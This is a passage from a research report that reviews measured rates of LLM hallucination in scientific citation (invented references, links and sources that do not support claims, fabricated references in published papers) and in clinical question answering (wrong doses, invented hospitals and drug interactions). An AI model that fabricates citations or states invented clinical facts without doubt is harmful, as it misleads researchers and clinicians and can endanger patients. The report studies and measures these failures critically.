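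Each task has its own typical errors. A model asked to find papers may invent one, with plausible authors, journal and year, or name a real paper but get the year or the DOI (a permanent identifier) wrong. A model that summarises the literature may cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, or draw a conclusion broader than its source. For example, if a trial finds lower vitamin B12 in 120 older men who took metformin for four years, the statement "Metformin lowers B12 in people with diabetes" goes beyond that result, even if it is true. A model that extracts results from a real paper can copy a number from the wrong group of patients or give one that isn't in the paper. Roig's trap questions about omitted details test for such invented values.

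Most published counts concern only whether references exist, which is much quicker to check than whether they support a claim.

### Early tests of chatbots

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked three models to find papers that met the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews about the shoulder's rotator cuff. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

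| Model | References produced | Hallucinated | Also in the original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 (39.6%) | 13 (9.4%) |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 (28.6%) | 16 (13.4%) |
| Bard | 104 | 95 (91.4%) | 0 |

The paper gives a total of 471 references, but the models produced only 362. The other 109 appear to be the references from the original reviews.

The rule allows one wrong detail, so a real paper cited with the wrong year passes. A reference could also pass without being useful. Of GPT-4's 85 references that passed, 69 were not among the papers that the human reviewers had selected.

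Aljamaan and Malki (2024) proposed a Reference Hallucination Score, which combines six bibliographic items with the reference's relevance to the prompt. They gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts and requested ten references for each. Bard produced none. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, while Perplexity scored 7, and Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Of the 500 references, 61.6% failed the relevance check and 33.8% failed the title check. The combined score does not separate these failures, because a real paper on the wrong subject and an invented paper both raise it.

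Some later studies also combine different faults in a single rate. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, reported hallucination rates of 7% for DeepSeek and 13% for ChatGPT, but their formula counts fake and inaccurate references together, so readers can't tell how many of the cited papers don't exist.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, often in the DOI. Only about 44% of the references were therefore both real and free of errors.

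*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 citations. When three or more models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. This is a simple way to filter out invented papers, but it probably favours famous papers over obscure ones, which researchers often need help finding. Agreement between models also doesn't show that the cited paper supports the claim.

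### Whether the cited source exists

Literature assistants can prevent most invented references by design. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, explains a typical method. The system retrieves papers from an index and gives each a label, such as R1 or R2. The model cites papers by these labels in its answer. An ordinary program then rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper and fills in the bibliographic details, so the model never writes a reference from memory.

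In 2026, Tay checked 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind and found that all 100 were real. An automated checker matched 93 to real papers, 14 of them with minor errors such as a wrong year, and Tay confirmed the other seven by hand. Tay describes the test as small and informal, and by the rule of three, finding no invented references among 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result agrees with the low hallucination scores that Aljamaan and Malki gave Elicit and SciSpace.

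Tools that cite the open web do worse. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and tools cited in answers to research questions. They classed a broken address as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, had a saved copy, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

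Each system hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. The pooled rate was 10.7% for two deep research tools and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search, but this gap reflects one product more than deep research in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research tool had a rate of 13.3% and supplied 73% of the addresses in the deep research group. OpenAI's deep research tool had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the pooled rate for ordinary search.

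Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, but the rates could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated.

They also put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to three models with search. The share of web addresses that didn't work, whether stale or hallucinated, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

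Dead links are fairly easy to fix. On a sample of 435 questions, the researchers let the models use a small program to check and replace their own links. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits. A closer check of a sample found that most of those pages were accessible or merely blocked.

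### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link to a relevant page can still be a bad citation. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports using web search, drawing on a set of 130 research questions. They paired each cited statement with its source and tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the statement. A program tested the links, and an LLM judge assessed topic and support. These are the results for five of the models:

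| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but more than half of its cited statements failed a test of whether the cited source supported them. Someone who only opened each link and glanced at the page would have found little wrong.

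Some of these failures may come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the analysis applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even though the model may not have meant to attribute all of them to that source. The judge also counted a statement as a failure when the judge was uncertain. It received at most 5,000 characters of each page when assessing relevance. If the same limit applied to the support test, it would have missed evidence further down. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but the published rates are still its estimates. The differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages, and newer models may do better.

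More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of statements supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. They suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong page. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

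A score for the whole report can hide such problems. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research tool scored highest for comprehensiveness and averaged 111 "effective" citations per report, far more than any other system. But its citation accuracy was well below that of Perplexity's tool. Rao and colleagues found that 13.3% of the web addresses in the Gemini tool's reports from the same benchmark were hallucinated.

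Literature assistants can have the same fault. The label check that Tay describes confirms that the system retrieved the paper, but the model may have taken the claim from a different paper or overstated the result. None of these studies separately reports how often conclusions are broader than their source. That rate would depend heavily on the checker's standard, as the earlier disagreement between LLM judges over overstatement showed.

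### Fabricated references in published papers

Many authors fail to catch invented references before they submit a paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to hallucination.

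By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities. This suggests about 147,000 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, so a handful of wholly fake papers can't explain the rise. Rates were higher in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. This supports the link to language models, although the method can't identify who or what invented any particular reference.

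Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, describe an audit that flagged individual references. It covered 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing the audit's verdicts and confirmed 91% of those the audit had flagged as fabricated. The design couldn't show how many fabricated references the audit missed.

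*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and notes that both found a sharp rise. Their estimates of its size differ greatly. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

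Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. The *Lancet* count is therefore close to a minimum. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that only language models raised the number of unmatched titles after 2022.

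*Nature*'s journalists took a third approach with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 turned out to have flagged references only to real works, and 13 were unclear. If the same proportion, 65 in roughly 4,000, held for all 7 million or so scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number could be higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

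Computer scientists have found hallucinated references in papers from their own conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one non-existent reference. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the set. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fewer in computing education, confirming 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in that field, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

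### How publishers have responded

Conferences have reacted most strictly. ACL (2026), a leading language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. EMNLP has arranged for GPTZero, a detection-software company, to screen every reference in every submission. Researchers whose paper has an unverifiable reference may lose the right to submit to the conference in 2026 and 2027.

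NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, was less decisive. An independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted for 2025. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) took the board's statement as a sign that the conference's leaders were unsure what to do.

The preprint server arXiv suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media reported in May 2026 that hallucinated references count as clear evidence, and that after the suspension authors must get new work accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires this peer review only in some cases and usually lifts the requirement after three accepted papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv had passed moderation,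 which was never designed to audit reference lists. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a newer limit on submissions in October, but this limit responds to the volume of papers rather than to their references.

Many journals now screen submissions. An editor at the *Review of International Political Economy* told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch many of them before publication.

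Publishers have done less about papers already in print. By February 2026, they had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit came out only in May, so many publishers may not have known about the fabricated references.

Editors and researchers disagree about how journals should handle papers with hallucinated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any such paper, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Maxim Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, and 91% of the affected papers had no more than two. Topaz's position is fairer to authors whose own data are sound, but it is harder to apply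 to review articles, whose conclusions come from the papers they cite. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper.

Nearly all of this screening tests whether a reference exists, so an author can pass it by citing real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations are the bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

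### What an unreported rate costs a scientist

These rules make authors responsible for every citation, so they need to know how much checking a tool's output requires. An accuracy score doesn't measure this, because a tool can answer a question correctly while citing pages that don't support its individual statements. Scientists often lack a figure for how often a tool's citations support its statements, since few of the health-care RAG studies described earlier reported checking this.

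Suppose a deep research tool writes a report with 40 citations, each attached to one statement. Onweller and colleagues measured the share of unsupported statements at 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 52.3% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, the report would contain about 9 unsupported statements if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it and about 21 if GPT-5.4 did. Link checks would hardly distinguish the two reports, since each would have fewer than one dead link on average.

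The difference matters more when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on three and errors occur independently, the chance that all three are supported is 0.768³, or about 45%, at the lower error rate and 0.477³, or about 11%, at the higher rate.

A published rate of bad citations helps a scientist decide how many to check, although it doesn't identify the bad ones. Checking 40 citations at five minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the rate is 1%, the scientist might reasonably check only the citations that the argument depends on. If it is 50%, the scientist might decide that searching the literature directly would be quicker. Without a rate, the scientist has to check everything or accept an unknown risk.

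A spot check only partly helps. If 9 of the 40 citations are bad, checking 10 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 2 are bad, the chance is 44%. A clean sample of 10 is good evidence that the tool isn't getting a quarter of its citations wrong, but it leaves the other 30 unverified.

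## Hallucination in clinical question answering

A clinician who asks a language model for advice often has only minutes to check the answer, and a mistake can change a patient's treatment. Researchers have measured hallucination rates from under 2% to about 90% in clinics, prescription checks and chatbots for patients. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions they used and how they counted hallucinations.

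### A tool for clinicians in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurement closest to everyday care. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had built GPT-4o into its electronic records. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't doctors. During a consultation, they could press a button to send the patient's notes, without identifying details, to the model. It replied with comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment, which they could ignore. The model relied on its training and had no access to Kenyan guidelines.

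A panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 of the model's responses (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). Fourteen involved a misread abbreviation or drug name. In one, a clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model took it to mean female genital circumcision. Eight contradicted the notes, and eight misinterpreted a measurement, such as an oxygen level of 95%, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers' comments on the other 20 were too vague to classify.

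The doctors also looked for advice that could harm the patient and found it in 115 responses (7.8%). Only 50 responses in the whole sample contained a recorded hallucination, so at least 65 of the potentially harmful responses had none. The most common faults were unsuitable medicines (54 responses) and failure to mention a serious alternative diagnosis (37). An omission isn't a hallucination, so a hallucination rate measures only part of the risk.

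### Giving the model better sources

Adding reliable drug information greatly reduced hallucination in a Chinese hospital. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had the open model Qwen3-14B check 213 prescriptions for problems such as an unsuitable dose. The model did this first from memory, then again with text from each drug's official package insert in the prompt. The system looked up each insert by the drug's code, which avoids the mismatches that a search by meaning can produce.

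The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) when it answered from memory and on 10 (4.7%) when it had the inserts. With the inserts, it no longer hallucinated on 33 of the original 42, but it still did on the other 9 and on one prescription that had been free of hallucinations.

The mix of errors also changed. Of the 42 original hallucinations, 19 were wrong dosing advice, 16 were invented drug interactions and 7 were false claims about what a drug treats. Eight of the 10 remaining hallucinations involved interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts.

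A pharmacist who reads only the model's warnings would see a higher hallucination rate. Of the 101 warnings the model gave from memory, 42% were hallucinated, compared with 11% of the 94 it gave with the inserts. The reviewers probably undercounted hallucinations in both cases, because they judged only explicit warnings and didn't check the model's reasons for approving a prescription.

The source a chatbot answers from also affects how often it hallucinates. For *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, researchers at Japan's National Cancer Center put 62 questions in Japanese to chatbots based on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One version of each chatbot answered from the centre's own website for patients, another from Google results and a third without any outside source. The table combines the two models, which gives 124 answers for each version. The last column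 is calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Unanswered | Hallucinated, share of questions | Hallucinated, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre's website | 72 (58%) | 2 (2%) | 2 of 52 (4%) |
| Google results | 44 (35%) | 22 (18%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| None | 0 | 48 (39%) | 48 of 124 (39%) |

The prompt instructed every chatbot to say when it didn't know the answer, but the chatbots without a source never did. When asked about hospitals for bile duct cancer in a district of Sapporo, they listed a hospital that doesn't exist. The chatbots restricted to the centre's website replied that the text didn't contain this information.

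With the website, the chatbots rarely hallucinated, but they left many questions unanswered. Half of the questions were on subjects the website didn't cover, and the chatbots correctly declined all of those. But GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did cover. GPT-3.5 declined only one of those 31, and produced both hallucinations.

Google results helped much less on subjects that the website did not cover. On covered subjects, 5 of the 42 answers based on Google contained hallucinations (12%). On uncovered subjects, 17 of 38 did (45%), compared with 21 of 62 answers from memory (34%). These last two samples are too small to show that searching made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it made them more reliable.

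A likely reason is the quality of the pages. The researchers didn't check what each search returned, but they note that the results included sites with exaggerated claims and unapproved treatments. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google-based chatbots named turkey tail, for which the reviewers found no good evidence. An answer that repeats such a page is false even though it is faithful to its source, like the answer from the misprinted leaflet.

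### Chatbots for patients

Products with web search had the highest rates in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, the heart failure audit described earlier. Reviewers found hallucinations in 40 of 432 responses (9.3%):

| Chatbot | Web search | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | 6 of 108 (5.6%) |
| ChatGPT | No | 8 of 108 (7.4%) |
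| Copilot | Yes | 10 of 108 (9.3%) |
| Perplexity | Yes | 16 of 108 (14.8%) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only clear differences were between Perplexity and the two products without search. The four products also differ in their models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that searching causes hallucinations. A fair test would run the same product with search on and off, as the cancer researchers did with their own chatbots.

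Newer models did better on questions about osteonecrosis of the hip. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, six models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, each answered 36 questions in English and Chinese. Across both languages, 8 of 432 responses (1.9%) contained a hallucination, and four of those eight came from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol.

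Every model had a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5 in both languages, so these errors did not show in the scores. The responses contained another 24 minor safety problems, all omissions of useful advice, which made omissions three times as common as hallucinations.

### Medical benchmarks

Models can hallucinate even when they are given the correct text. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) gave Llama-70B-Instruct passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Annotators with medical training compared each pair with its passage and flagged hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 pairs (19.7%). This rate may not apply to ordinary use, because writing exam questions is a different task from answering a doctor's question.

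The paper also reports that 98.8% of the pairs received the highest plausibility rating, and cites this as evidence that hallucinated text usually looks convincing. But the annotators were rating relevance to general practice, so a pair about a common disease could earn the top rating even if its answer was obviously wrong.

In a second experiment, clinicians compared eight models' answers to questions from the verified set. When asked to list every contraindication to metformin (reason not to prescribe it), six of the eight models left out true ones or added unsupported ones. Rewording questions negatively, such as by asking which tuberculosis drug is not safe for a patient with HIV instead of which one is safe, raised hallucination rates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Colelough and colleagues also report that hallucinations fell from 27.1% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% in one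 with 70 billion. That comparison is hard to assess because they name no 1-billion-parameter model among those they tested.

Hallucination rates are higher on benchmarks that include traps. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on complex clinical tasks with traps such as guidelines that don't exist. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and some open models exceeded 57%.

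### Why the rates can't be ranked

The main studies counted different things:

| Subject | Models and date | What counted as a hallucination | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care in Kenya | GPT-4o, July–September 2024 | Fabricated or clinically inaccurate information | Response | 50 of 1,469 (3.4%) |
| Cancer, from a curated website | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, May–September 2024 | Invented, incorrect or unsupported content that could cause medical harm, even if hedged | Question | 2 of 124 (2%) |
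| Prescriptions, from memory | Qwen3-14B, prescriptions from October–November 2025 | A contradiction of the package insert or established guidance | Prescription | 42 of 213 (19.7%) |
| Heart failure | Four chatbots, August 2025 | A clinically meaningful statement that conflicts with guidelines, lacks evidence or could mislead patients | Response | 40 of 432 (9.3%) |
| Osteonecrosis of the hip | Six models, by August 2026 | Any factual claim that the reference sources contradicted or did not support | Response | 8 of 432 (1.9%) |
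| Medical textbooks | Llama-70B-Instruct, published February 2026 | False, invented or irrelevant content, or failure to follow the input | Question and answer pair | 1,090 of 5,543 (19.7%) |
| Orthodontics | Five models, May–June 2026 | Any unsupported content, including citations that the checker could not verify | Response | 449 of 500 (89.8%) |

Two of the rates are 19.7%, but they measure different errors under different conditions. One is the share of prescriptions for which a small model gave a false warning when it had no reference text. The other is the share of exam questions on which a larger model hallucinated while using a textbook.

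The definitions also differ on whether a hedged statement can be a hallucination. The cancer researchers counted the statement that eating a lot of sugar "may potentially" make cancer grow, because a patient could be harmed by acting on it. Under this report's working definition, that statement is an error but not a hallucination. For invented treatments and appliances, by contrast, the orthodontic audit counted only responses that expressed no doubt.

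Even the two studies with 432 responses can't reliably measure progress. The fall from 9.3% to 1.9% between August 2025 and August 2026 is encouraging, particularly because the later study's definition was in some ways stricter. But the diseases, questions and reviewers were different, and all six of the newer models could search the web. Some of the improvement probably comes from better models. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask old and new models the same questions and have the same people mark the answers.

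### General and medical models

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying one definition to 11 models, which it tested on seven tasks in medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. The study counted output as a medical hallucination if it was false, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision.

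Seven of the models were general and four had special training on medical text. The general models did better, with a median of 76.6% of responses free of hallucination, against 51.3% for the medical models. The published test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and strong reasoning rather than narrow medical training. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest commercial models of its time, and a small model with medical training could perform worse because it is smaller. A better test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

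The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is stronger, because each model was compared with itself. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of responses without a hallucination rose from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating roughly three-quarters of its hallucinated responses. Doctors attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and fewer to missing knowledge. This suggests that retrieval alone won't prevent most of these errors, since the model often has the facts but combines them wrongly.

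The same project surveyed 70 clinicians from several countries and reports that 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70 (64 would be 91.4% and 65 would be 92.9%), so some respondents may have skipped questions. Seventy people can't represent the world's clinicians, and those who had already seen a hallucination may have been more willing to respond. The results show that many clinicians who use these models have noticed hallucinations, but not how often hallucinations occur.

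### Errors that could change treatment

In the orthodontic audit described earlier, Allaf and Ozcan used three levels of severity to test whether a hallucination rate alone reflects the danger to patients. A clinical error, such as an invented treatment protocol, could change what happens to the patient. An operational error, such as an invented appliance, could waste time or money. An epistemic error, such as a citation that no database contains, makes the advice harder to check.

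The audit used 45 questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real ones. As with Roig's trap questions, any detailed explanation must be invented, so a good response has to question the premise. The correct response is therefore known in advance, whereas for ordinary questions it depends on experts' judgement. In an earlier orthodontic study, the three specialists who set the standard agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49).

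A program could therefore do most of the marking. It counted a response as accepting the invention if the response had at least 500 characters and matched none of 36 phrasing patterns that express doubt. The rule is quick and consistent, but it would miscount a long reply that rejected the premise in words the patterns didn't cover.

Of the 500 responses, 449 contained a hallucination of some kind, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one at the clinical level. Citations accounted for most of the difference. In 78 responses, the only recorded fault was a citation the program couldn't look up because its database request failed. These failures are not evidence about the model, so the table also gives the rates without these cases.

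| Model | Any hallucination | Without failed look-ups | Clinical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The ranking hardly changes when only clinical errors count. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places, but that swap already appears once the failed look-ups are removed. The abstract's statement that the measures "rank models differently" is therefore true only of these two models, which are nearly tied.

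The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points for hallucinations of any kind to 6 at the clinical level, partly because the clinical rates are lower. In relative terms the gap is slightly wider, since Llama's clinical rate is 1.6 times Claude's, compared with 1.4 times for hallucinations of any kind. The audit doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because it was too small to separate any two of them at the clinical level. It had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

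The study shows that a model's total hallucination rate can depend mostly on its citations. Llama gave an average of 10.8 citations per response, and the program that checked them could find no record of 49%. Claude gave an average of 3.0, of which 16% were untraceable. A hospital could therefore lower Llama's total considerably by turning off citations, without removing any invented treatments.

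The clinical rate depends on choices that others might make differently. Allaf and Ozcan assigned levels mainly by the kind of thing invented, and no outside clinician judged how dangerous each response was. They put invented appliances at the operational level, although an orthodontist who looked for one in place of a suitable device would be making a clinical error. Moving appliances to the clinical level raises the rate from 13.0% to 24.8%. They also counted invented protocols only on the trap questions, which partly explains why clinical errors appeared in 60 of 225 responses to those questions and only 5 of 275 responses to the others.

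The heart failure reviewers graded the statements themselves. They rated an error as moderate if it could affect how a patient took medicines or sought care, and as high if it could encourage an unsafe act, delay emergency treatment or contradict a core treatment. All 40 hallucinated responses were rated low or moderate. This method takes more expert time, but it is closer to what a hospital needs to know. It still can't account for individual patients, because advice that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

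### From a wrong dose to a patient

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the highest daily dose of metformin for a 70-year-old with poor kidney function. The local guideline allows 1,000 mg at this level of function. The chatbot answers "2,000 mg", a common dose for people with healthy kidneys, and gives no sign of doubt. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so at that dose the drug could build up and, in rare cases, cause a dangerous excess of acid in the blood.

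Several people could stop the error before it harms the patient:

1. **The doctor** could look up the dose in the guideline before prescribing. In Kenya, reviewers judged that clinicians had fully or partly followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%).
2. **The prescribing software** could raise an alert. A simple limit on the daily dose would let 2,000 mg through, so the software would also have to check the kidney result.
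3. **The pharmacist** could question the prescription. In the study by Liu, Ding and colleagues, two junior pharmacists working without help noticed 5 of 11 unsuitable doses. With the model's warnings and the package inserts, they noticed all 11. But they had no kidney results, and would need them to catch this error.
4. **The patient** could notice that the dose has changed and ask why. If nobody does, a later blood test or a new symptom may reveal the problem.

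Together, the Kenyan and Chinese figures give a rough idea of the risk. If the doctor follows the advice 58% of the time and the pharmacist misses the wrong dose 55% of the time, about 32% of such errors would get past both. This assumes the two checks are independent, but a pharmacist may trust that the doctor had a reason for the dose, or may consult the same model and get the same wrong answer.

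The 58% may also overstate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases and found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Many other cases were matters of judgement, and one reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37 cases rated as major.

A hallucination can also turn a correct dose into a wrong one. In the Chinese study, the model wrongly flagged 15 suitable prescriptions even with the package inserts. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of these warnings and accepted the other 5, and they also dismissed one correct warning. Overall, they were still more accurate with the model than without it (97.2% against 82.6%). This is a good argument for using such a tool, as long as the pharmacist reads the whole prescription and not just the warnings.

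### Evidence of actual harm

The Kenyan study is the only one in this section that examined patient outcomes. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the model's harmful advice, but clinicians had acted on that advice in only 67 cases. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 4.5%. The study used existing records, so it could also have missed a patient who got worse and went to another clinic.

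Even a low rate of harm could affect many people. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during the three months. If the sample was typical, they followed harmful advice in about 1,700 of those consultations. If 1% of those cases had led to harm, about 17 patients would have been hurt, but the 67 cases that the reviewers examined could easily have included none of them.

The tool may have prevented more harm than it caused. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' own initial notes (37%). Clinicians reduced or removed a risk after reading the model's advice in 118 consultations, compared with 67 in which they followed harmful advice. In 362 consultations, they kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice from the model. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether patients did better overall. A controlled trial in Kenya was under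 way when the results appeared.

The other evidence is indirect. Reviewers rated what could happen if someone followed the heart failure and osteonecrosis answers, but no patient actually followed them. The clinicians surveyed by Kim, Jeong and colleagues said that, in their opinion, hallucinations can cause harm. A wrong dose could injure someone, but these studies don't show how often that happens.

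### What a hospital can't judge from accuracy

A hospital choosing a system often has little more than an accuracy score, since many health-care studies publish no separate hallucination rate and the main reporting guidelines don't specifically ask for one. The cancer chatbots show how badly that score can mislead. Suppose every answer without a hallucination had counted as correct, which is generous, because some were unclear. These would be the results for the 124 questions:

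| Source | Accuracy at best | Questions with a hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 39% |
| Google results | 47% | 18% |
| Cancer centre's website | 40% | 2% |

As with systems A and B, the most accurate chatbot gave the most false or unsupported answers. A hospital might reasonably decide that the safest chatbot declines too many questions to be useful, but it needs both columns to make that decision.

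Accuracy also doesn't show which errors to guard against. The Chinese hospital learned that most of the remaining hallucinations involved drug interactions, so it could have a pharmacist check every prescription for three or more drugs with particular care. It could not have learned this from an accuracy score of 95%. A hospital also can't tell from accuracy how many errors would be dangerous, or whether its staff would notice them.

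Some errors will appear only with a hospital's own records. A published benchmark is unlikely to contain the abbreviation "FGC" or patients who live at 1,800 metres. Reviewing 300 responses from a local trial would be enough to estimate a hallucination rate of around 3% to within about 2 percentage points. Annotators in the textbook study averaged two minutes per judgement. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 10 hours, and two independent reviewers would need about 20 hours in total.
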